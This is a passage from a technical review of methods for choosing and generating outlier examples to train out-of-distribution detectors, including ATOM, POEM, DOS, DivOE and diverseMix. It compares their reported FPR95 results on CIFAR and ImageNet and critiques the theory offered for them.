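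The synthetic sets had a milder form of the same advantage, because each imitated a kind of text that Abbas and colleagues already planned to test. Good results therefore show that a language model can imitate a known kind of OOD text, but they are weaker evidence about kinds nobody thought to request.

The size of the language model had a modest effect. FPR95 on film reviews was 13.6% with outliers from the 8B version of Llama 3 and 10.2% with outliers from the 70B version. On mathematics, it was zero with both. Abbas and colleagues note that larger models usually write more varied text, but these results don't separate the effect of variety from that of quality.

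Their experiment with additional datasets tests variety more directly. They trained one detector on synthetic statements about minorities, a second on those plus synthetic mathematics problems, and a third on both plus synthetic programming problems, then tested each on all three kinds of text. The second reached an FPR95 of zero on programming problems without having trained on any. As they added datasets, the detectors trained on synthetic outliers also performed more like those trained on real ones.

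Adding one kind of text to the training outliers thus helped the detector reject another kind that was still missing from them, as developers hope varied outliers will. However, both kinds were easy to reject because mathematics and code look very different from reader comments. A detector that has learned to reject one may need little more to reject the other. Synthetic outliers had done worse than real ones on text similar to the comments, and the experiment added no further kinds of such text.

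## How is a varied set of negatives chosen from a large pool?

A pool of collected images can hold many more kinds of image than anyone would think to request from a generator. One common pool, a low-resolution version of ImageNet, has 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 classes. But a detector usually trains on only part of the pool in each epoch (one pass through the normal data). With CIFAR-100 as the normal data and one outlier per normal image, it trains on 50,000 outliers per epoch, about 4% of this pool.

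Random selection keeps the pool's mix of images, but the classifier learns little from many of them because they look so unlike the normal data that it already rejects them. Choosing harder outliers avoids this problem but can produce a narrow training set from a varied pool.

### Taking the hardest outliers

Chen, Li and colleagues (2020), in *ATOM*, train a classifier with a reject class and let it choose its own outliers. Each epoch works as follows:

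1. The program draws 400,000 random candidates from the pool.
2. The classifier computes the reject-class probability of each one.
3. The program sorts the candidates so that those with the lowest probability, the hardest, come first.
4. It skips a share $q$ of the list and takes the next 100,000.
5. The classifier trains on these outliers and the normal data.

ATOM also alters half of the outliers in each batch to make them harder to detect. A version called NTOM leaves this out.

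The ranking does not compare candidates with each other, so if the classifier is bad at rejecting pictures of dogs, most of the selected images can be dogs. Once it has learned to reject them, another kind of image moves to the top. The selection can shift from one kind to the next, much as a collapsed GAN's outputs move from cluster to cluster.

The hardest candidates may also not be outliers. Suppose 1% of the 400,000 candidates show a normal class. A random selection of 50,000 would contain about 500 of them (1%), but the hardest 50,000 could contain all 4,000 (8%), and the classifier would learn to reject normal images. The ImageNet pool carries this risk because some of its classes overlap with those of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Researchers usually train on random crops of its images, which makes the overlapping objects less likely to be visible.

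Chen and colleagues skipped the very hardest candidates. They used a separate set of validation images to choose $q$, which was 0.125 for CIFAR-10 and 0.5 for CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-100, ATOM skipped the hardest 200,000 candidates and trained on images from the easier half. Its average FPR95 was 32.3%, compared with 49.2% for ordinary outlier exposure.

Later comparisons on CIFAR-100 found little or no benefit from NTOM over random selection, and one found that it did much worse.

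### Adding exploration

Ming, Fan and Li (2022), in *POEM*, keep the preference for hard outliers but add randomness to the choice. Their method fits a linear model to the network's feature vectors $\phi(x)$, with a target of 3 for outliers and $-3$ for normal images. A candidate with a value near 0 lies close to the boundary. Instead of one best set of weights, the method keeps a probability distribution over possible weights, the posterior. In each epoch it does the following:

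1. It draws one set of weights $w$ at random from the posterior.
2. It computes $|w\cdot\phi(x)|$ for 400,000 random candidates and takes the 50,000 with the smallest values.
3. It trains the network on them with the energy loss.
4. It updates the posterior with the features of recent normal images and outliers.

For example, suppose the best estimate is 0.5 for candidate A and 3 for candidate B. A greedy rule always picks A because its estimate is closer to zero. If the estimate for A is almost certain but the one for B has a standard deviation of 3, B comes out closer to zero in about 8% of draws. The method therefore sometimes picks kinds of image for which the model's estimates are uncertain.

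This adds variety between epochs, but not necessarily within one, because all 50,000 outliers in an epoch come from the same draw and may resemble each other.

With CIFAR-100 as normal data and the ImageNet pool, POEM's average FPR95 was 15.1%, compared with 19.3% for random selection with the same loss and 20.0% for NTOM. Combining POEM's selection with NTOM's reject class gave 17.1%, so about 60% of POEM's lead over NTOM came from the selection and the rest from the loss. Training on three times as many random outliers barely helped, giving 19.2%.

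They also support the choice of boundary outliers with a theorem about two Gaussian clouds, one of normal data and one of outliers, and a simple classifier built from the difference between the clouds' averages. The guarantee improves as the selected outliers get closer to the boundary, but the theorem doesn't compare them with random outliers.

In a short calculation original to this report, random outliers give a lower error rate than outliers right on the boundary. It assumes that each cloud's centre lies three standard deviations from the boundary and that there are as many examples of each kind as dimensions. The error rate is about 0.18% with random outliers and 0.33% with boundary outliers. The boundary outliers' average lies closer to the normal data, so the difference between the averages is smaller relative to the noise. A deep network can draw a much more flexible boundary, and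 any benefit there has to be shown by experiments.

### One outlier from each cluster

Diverse Outlier Sampling (DOS), by Jiang, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *DOS*, compares candidates with each other before choosing the hard ones. It makes a new selection for every mini-batch, the small group of examples in one training step:

1. The classifier computes a feature vector and a reject-class probability for each candidate in the mini-batch.
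2. The program divides each feature vector by its length.
3. It groups the vectors with k-means, which looks for clusters whose members lie close to their cluster's centre. There are as many clusters as normal images in the mini-batch, 64 by default.
4. It takes the hardest candidate from each cluster, the one with the lowest reject-class probability.
5. The classifier trains on the normal images and these outliers, with a reject class.

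The second step prevents long vectors from dominating the clusters. For example, two vectors that point in the same direction but have lengths 1 and 10 are 9 apart, while two perpendicular vectors of length 1 are only 1.4 apart. Without the division, k-means would tend to separate the first pair and group the second. The division makes the first pair identical and leaves the second pair 1.4 apart.

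Suppose a mini-batch has six candidates in three clusters, and the budget is three outliers.

| Candidate | Cluster | Reject-class probability | Greedy choice | DOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terrier | Dogs | 10% | Yes | Yes |
| Spaniel | Dogs | 15% | Yes | No |
| Poodle | Dogs | 20% | Yes | No |
| Stone bridge | Bridges | 30% | No | Yes |
| Steel bridge | Bridges | 60% | No | No |
| Woven cloth | Fabrics | 40% | No | Yes |

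The greedy rule picks three images of dogs, while DOS picks one image of each kind. This adds variety, but the outliers are easier on average, with a mean training loss of 1.47 instead of 1.94. DOS also limits the damage from normal images in the pool, because if they form their own cluster, they can fill only one place in the mini-batch.

### Biased and uniform selection

Jiang and colleagues first tested whether variety matters. Their normal data were CIFAR-100, and their pool was TI-300K, a set of 300,000 images from 80 Million Tiny Images. They used a pretrained network to divide the pool into six clusters, then built training sets of equal size, taking images from a single cluster for a biased set and evenly from all six for a uniform set. Training on the uniform set gave a much lower FPR95. With the biased set, more OOD images had scores close to those of normal images.

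This comparison is better controlled than the earlier experiments with house numbers because the normal data, the pool and the number of outliers stay the same. But the result may depend on which cluster supplied the biased set, since some clusters may be more useful than others.

The test also doesn't show that greedy selection is narrow enough to cause harm. A greedy set took nearly twice as many outliers from one cluster as from another. If the six clusters' shares were evenly spaced between those two, the set would still be as varied as one spread evenly over 5.8 clusters. Greedy selection could be narrow within each cluster, which six clusters are too coarse to reveal.

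As a second check, outliers from DOS had a much higher Calinski-Harabasz index than those from the greedy rule, though a high index can also come from tighter clusters. The two sets of outliers were about equally hard.

### How well DOS works

The main experiment compares average FPR95 over six OOD test sets, with CIFAR-100 as normal data. The second pool is based on ImageNet.

| Selection | Training loss | TI-300K pool | ImageNet pool |
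|---|---|---|---|
| Random (outlier exposure) | Uniform probabilities | 47.1% | 10.0% |
| Random | Energy | 37.7% | 9.4% |
| Random | Reject class | 39.9% | 7.6% |
| Hardest (NTOM) | Reject class | 50.2% | 8.0% |
| Posterior sampling (POEM) | Energy | 55.7% | 6.9% |
| One per cluster (DOS) | Reject class | 24.4% | 3.2% |

Jiang and colleagues emphasise that DOS improves on NTOM by 25.8 points, but NTOM did worse than random selection. The fairer comparison is with random selection using the same loss, where DOS reduces error by 15.5 points with TI-300K and by 4.4 points with the richer ImageNet pool. The absolute reduction is smaller with the ImageNet pool because there is less error to remove, but the relative reduction is larger, at 58% compared with 39%.

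Changing the pool helped more than changing the selection method. With random selection and a reject class, moving from TI-300K to the ImageNet pool lowered FPR95 by 32.3 points. The two pools differ in size, subject and image processing, so variety may explain only part of the improvement.

POEM's poor result with TI-300K may be weak evidence against its selection rule. Its classifier labeled only 63.4% of normal test images correctly, compared with 75.5% for DOS, so something went wrong in training. POEM also usually scores 400,000 candidates per epoch, more than TI-300K contains.

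The average hides large differences between the test sets. The next table uses TI-300K.

| OOD inputs | Outlier exposure | Random, reject class | DOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 42.6% | 27.8% | 13.1% |
| LSUN scenes, cropped | 34.1% | 28.5% | 20.0% |
| LSUN scenes, resized | 45.7% | 38.1% | 8.2% |
| iSUN scenes | 48.6% | 42.2% | 10.3% |
| Textures | 57.0% | 47.7% | 34.9% |
| Places365 scenes | 54.7% | 54.9% | 59.6% |

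On Places365, DOS did about five points worse than random selection with either loss. With a reject class, about two thirds of its average gain over random selection comes from the resized LSUN images and iSUN. All of these sets contain scenes, so better coverage of scenes can't easily explain why DOS did so well on some and failed on another. Traces of image processing might explain the difference. Doorenbos and colleagues found that such traces strongly affected detection in their diffusion experiments, but nobody has repeated that test with DOS.

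The problem on Places365 disappeared with the ImageNet pool. FPR95 was 12.7% for DOS, 23.9% for random selection with a reject class and 30.9% for outlier exposure. TI-300K may contain too few useful scenes, whichever selection rule is used.

### Other losses, data and clusters

DOS also does better without a reject class. With the energy loss and TI-300K, FPR95 was 29.4% for DOS, 37.7% for random selection and 84.7% for NTOM's greedy rule. The greedy rule's FPR95 may be so high because hard outliers from a narrow selection are especially disruptive with the energy loss, but Jiang and colleagues didn't investigate the cause.

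The DOS experiments also used ten ImageNet classes as normal data and the other 990 as the pool. DOS reached 20.7% (lower is better), ordinary outlier exposure 23.8%, random selection with a reject class 28.5% and NTOM 52.6%. NTOM's greedy selection therefore did worse than ReAct, which reached 31.4% without outliers by limiting unusually high activations in a trained network. DOS was also less sensitive to pool size, since it still reached 22.0% with a quarter of the images.

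Starting from a pretrained CLIP model instead made the differences much smaller, with 3.4% for DOS, 4.1% for outlier exposure and 7.4% for NTOM. This fits the earlier finding that good features reduce the need for well-chosen outliers.

DOS's performance depends heavily on how it forms clusters. On the ten ImageNet classes, ordinary k-means gave 20.7%, while agglomerative clustering, which repeatedly merges the closest groups, gave 38.4%. Using only the seeding step of a k-means variant, which picks centres that are far apart, gave 48.2%. That is worse than random selection, so picking points far apart isn't enough on its own. Detection also got worse with fewer clusters.

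Clustering took 12% of the training time on CIFAR-100 with TI-300K, but DOS needed fewer epochs to reach its best results.

### Moving outliers towards the boundary

Selection can't produce a kind of outlier that the pool lacks. Zhu, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Diversified Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection via Informative Extrapolation*, therefore alter some of the outliers during training. Their method, DivOE, adds a small change $\delta$ to a share $r$ of the $n$ outliers in a batch and trains on

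$$\frac{1}{(1-r)n}\sum_{\text{unchanged}}\ell(x)+\frac{1}{rn}\sum_{\text{altered}}\max_{\delta}\,\ell(x+\delta),$$

where $\ell$ is the penalty for confidence. To find $\delta$, the program repeatedly moves every pixel value a small step in the direction that raises the penalty, up to a fixed limit. The altered outliers end up where the classifier is too confident, which tends to be closer to the normal data.

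As with the noise images of Hein and colleagues, each search in DivOE stays near its own starting image. This prevents collapse, but a photograph of a bridge still shows a bridge after the search. DivOE therefore makes a given set of outliers harder and fills in some of the space around each one, without adding new subjects. Zhu and colleagues adapted their theorem from the one for POEM, so it concerns closeness to the boundary, not variety.

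In its original paper, DivOE had a lower average FPR95 than the methods it was compared with. The results of a later test were less encouraging. On CIFAR-100, FPR95 was 18.9% for DivOE and 19.5% for outlier exposure, a gap well within DivOE's standard deviation of 2.6 points. On CIFAR-10, DivOE was slightly worse, at 11.4% compared with 9.7%. The outlier exposure figures in that test match those Ming and colleagues had published earlier, so differences in training may affect the comparison.

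### Mixing outliers

That test comes from Yao, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection with Diversification (Provably)*. Their own method, diverseMix, makes new outliers by blending pairs from the pool:

$$\hat x=\lambda x_i+(1-\lambda)x_j$$

With $\lambda=0.5$, every pixel is the average of the two originals, as in a double exposure. Ordinary mixup, a standard technique for enlarging training sets, draws $\lambda$ from the same distribution for all pairs. DiverseMix adapts it to the detector's scores $S$, which are higher for images that look more normal:

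$$\lambda\sim\mathrm{Beta}(\hat s_i\alpha,\;\hat s_j\alpha),\qquad \hat s_i=\frac{e^{S(x_i)/T}}{e^{S(x_i)/T}+e^{S(x_j)/T}}$$

The Beta distribution gives numbers between 0 and 1, and here their average is $\hat s_i$. For CIFAR-100, $\alpha=4$ and $T=10$. If one outlier scores 20 and the other 6, then $\hat s_i=0.80$, so the first makes up 80% of the blend on average, compared with half if their scores were equal. The blends are therefore closer, on average, to the outlier that is harder for the detector.

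### The bound

Yao and colleagues justify mixing with a bound on the error of a detector $h$. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\mathrm{error}(h)\le\hat\epsilon(h)+\epsilon(h,h^*_{\text{aux}})+\sup_{h'\in\mathcal H^*_{\text{aux}}}\epsilon(h',h^*_{\text{ood}})+\mathcal R+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2M}}+\beta.$$

Here $\hat\epsilon(h)$ is the error on the $M$ training examples. The second term measures how far $h$ is from an ideal detector for the training distribution, weighted by the difference between the training and test distributions. $\mathcal R$ grows with the flexibility of the network, and $\beta$ is four times the lowest error any detector could achieve on the test distribution.

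The third term is the reason to use varied outliers. It is the largest disagreement between an ideal detector for the test distribution and any detector in $\mathcal H^*_{\text{aux}}$, the set of all detectors that do as well as possible on the normal data and the training outliers.

Suppose the OOD inputs are letters, emoji, textures and dogs in equal numbers, and the only training outliers are letters. A detector can reject all letters and still accept everything else, so in the worst case it is wrong on 75% of OOD inputs. Adding emoji to the outliers rules out detectors that accept emoji and lowers the worst case to 50%. Adding more kinds of outlier can only shrink the set of possible detectors, so the worst-case error can't rise.

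To apply this to mixing, Yao and colleagues assume that a blend of two outliers from different classes belongs to neither class, as long as $\lambda$ isn't too close to 0 or 1. They conclude that blends add new classes to the outliers and so lower the bound or leave it unchanged.

### How far the proof supports the method

Lowering the bound on the worst-case error doesn't guarantee a lower error in practice, because training doesn't select for the worst detector that fits the data. In the experiments with a few outliers, a network could reject many kinds of image after training on one.

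The bound is probably also too loose to be very informative about actual error rates. The proof relies on networks that can approximate almost any function. Such networks can fit any labels on the training examples, which makes $\mathcal R$ so large that the bound is no lower than the error rate of guessing.

The step from variety to mixing has a more specific gap. The assumption is only that a blend of two classes belongs to neither of them. It doesn't follow that the blend belongs to no other class in the pool, though the proof treats this as clear. If three classes lie at 0, 1 and 2 on a line, the midpoint between the first and the third falls on the second.

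The blend also has to lie outside the normal data. If the outliers lie on a circle around the normal data, the midpoint between two opposite outliers is the centre of the circle, and training on it as a negative would teach the detector to reject normal data. This may not happen often with images, because blends of photographs rarely look like ordinary photographs.

But their strange appearance also limits the benefit, because the third term includes only errors on inputs that occur in the test distribution. If no OOD input looks like a double exposure, learning to reject double exposures may not lower that term at all.

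Finally, the proof covers mixing in general and not the adaptive rule. An ablation, which compares versions of the method, shows how much each contributes to FPR95:

| Outliers | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| No mixing | 5.4% | 16.3% |
| CutMix | 5.8% | 16.0% |
| Ordinary mixup | 4.0% | 12.6% |
| diverseMix | 1.9% | 8.5% |

On both datasets, the adaptive rule accounts for more than half of the improvement over no mixing. Since it favours outliers that are hard for the detector, the improvement may come from difficulty as much as from variety. CutMix, which pastes part of one image onto another, also combines two subjects but made almost no difference, which suggests that new combinations of subjects are not enough.

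On a larger benchmark, with 200 ImageNet classes as normal data and the other 800 as the pool, diverseMix helped only with OOD inputs far from the normal data. Its FPR95 on those inputs was 48.6%, compared with 55.0% for outlier exposure. On OOD inputs close to the normal data, its FPR95 was slightly higher than outlier exposure's, 59.8% compared with 59.1%.

### Changing only the number of classes

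The best evidence in this work that variety helps is an experiment that doesn't depend on the proof. Yao and colleagues kept CIFAR-100 as the normal data and reduced the ImageNet pool in two ways. They first cut its size to 10% while keeping all 1,000 classes, and detection stayed fairly stable. They then held the size at 10%, about 128,000 images, and reduced the number of classes in steps from 1,000 to 100. Detection became much worse for every method they tested, including diverseMix.

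This separates the number of kinds of outlier from the number of images, which most experiments on generated outliers don't do. It also fits the POEM experiments, where tripling the number of random outliers barely helped. It is unclear which classes were removed, and losing a few that resemble the test images could do more harm than the general loss of variety.

The 100 normal classes of CIFAR-100 may explain why variety mattered more here than in the single-class tests of Ruff and colleagues.

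### Comparing the methods

The best results on CIFAR-100 with the ImageNet pool are 3.2% for DOS and 8.5% for diverseMix, but they aren't directly comparable because neither paper tested the two methods under the same conditions. The papers also got very different results for the same earlier methods. POEM scored 6.9% in the experiments of Jiang and colleagues and 15.1% in those of Yao and colleagues, while NTOM scored 8.0% and 18.8%. Details such as the choice of Places365 images and the cropping of LSUN can change the averages.

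DOS and diverseMix could also be used together, since DOS chooses outliers and diverseMix alters them. A useful experiment would test both random selection and DOS with each of three options: no mixing, ordinary mixup and diverseMix, using the same loss throughout.

The pools in these papers contained real photographs, but DOS needs only feature vectors and reject-class probabilities, so it would run on generated images without changes. In an unbalanced pool, such as the street-scene outliers made mostly from animal prompts, it might keep animals from filling most of each mini-batch.
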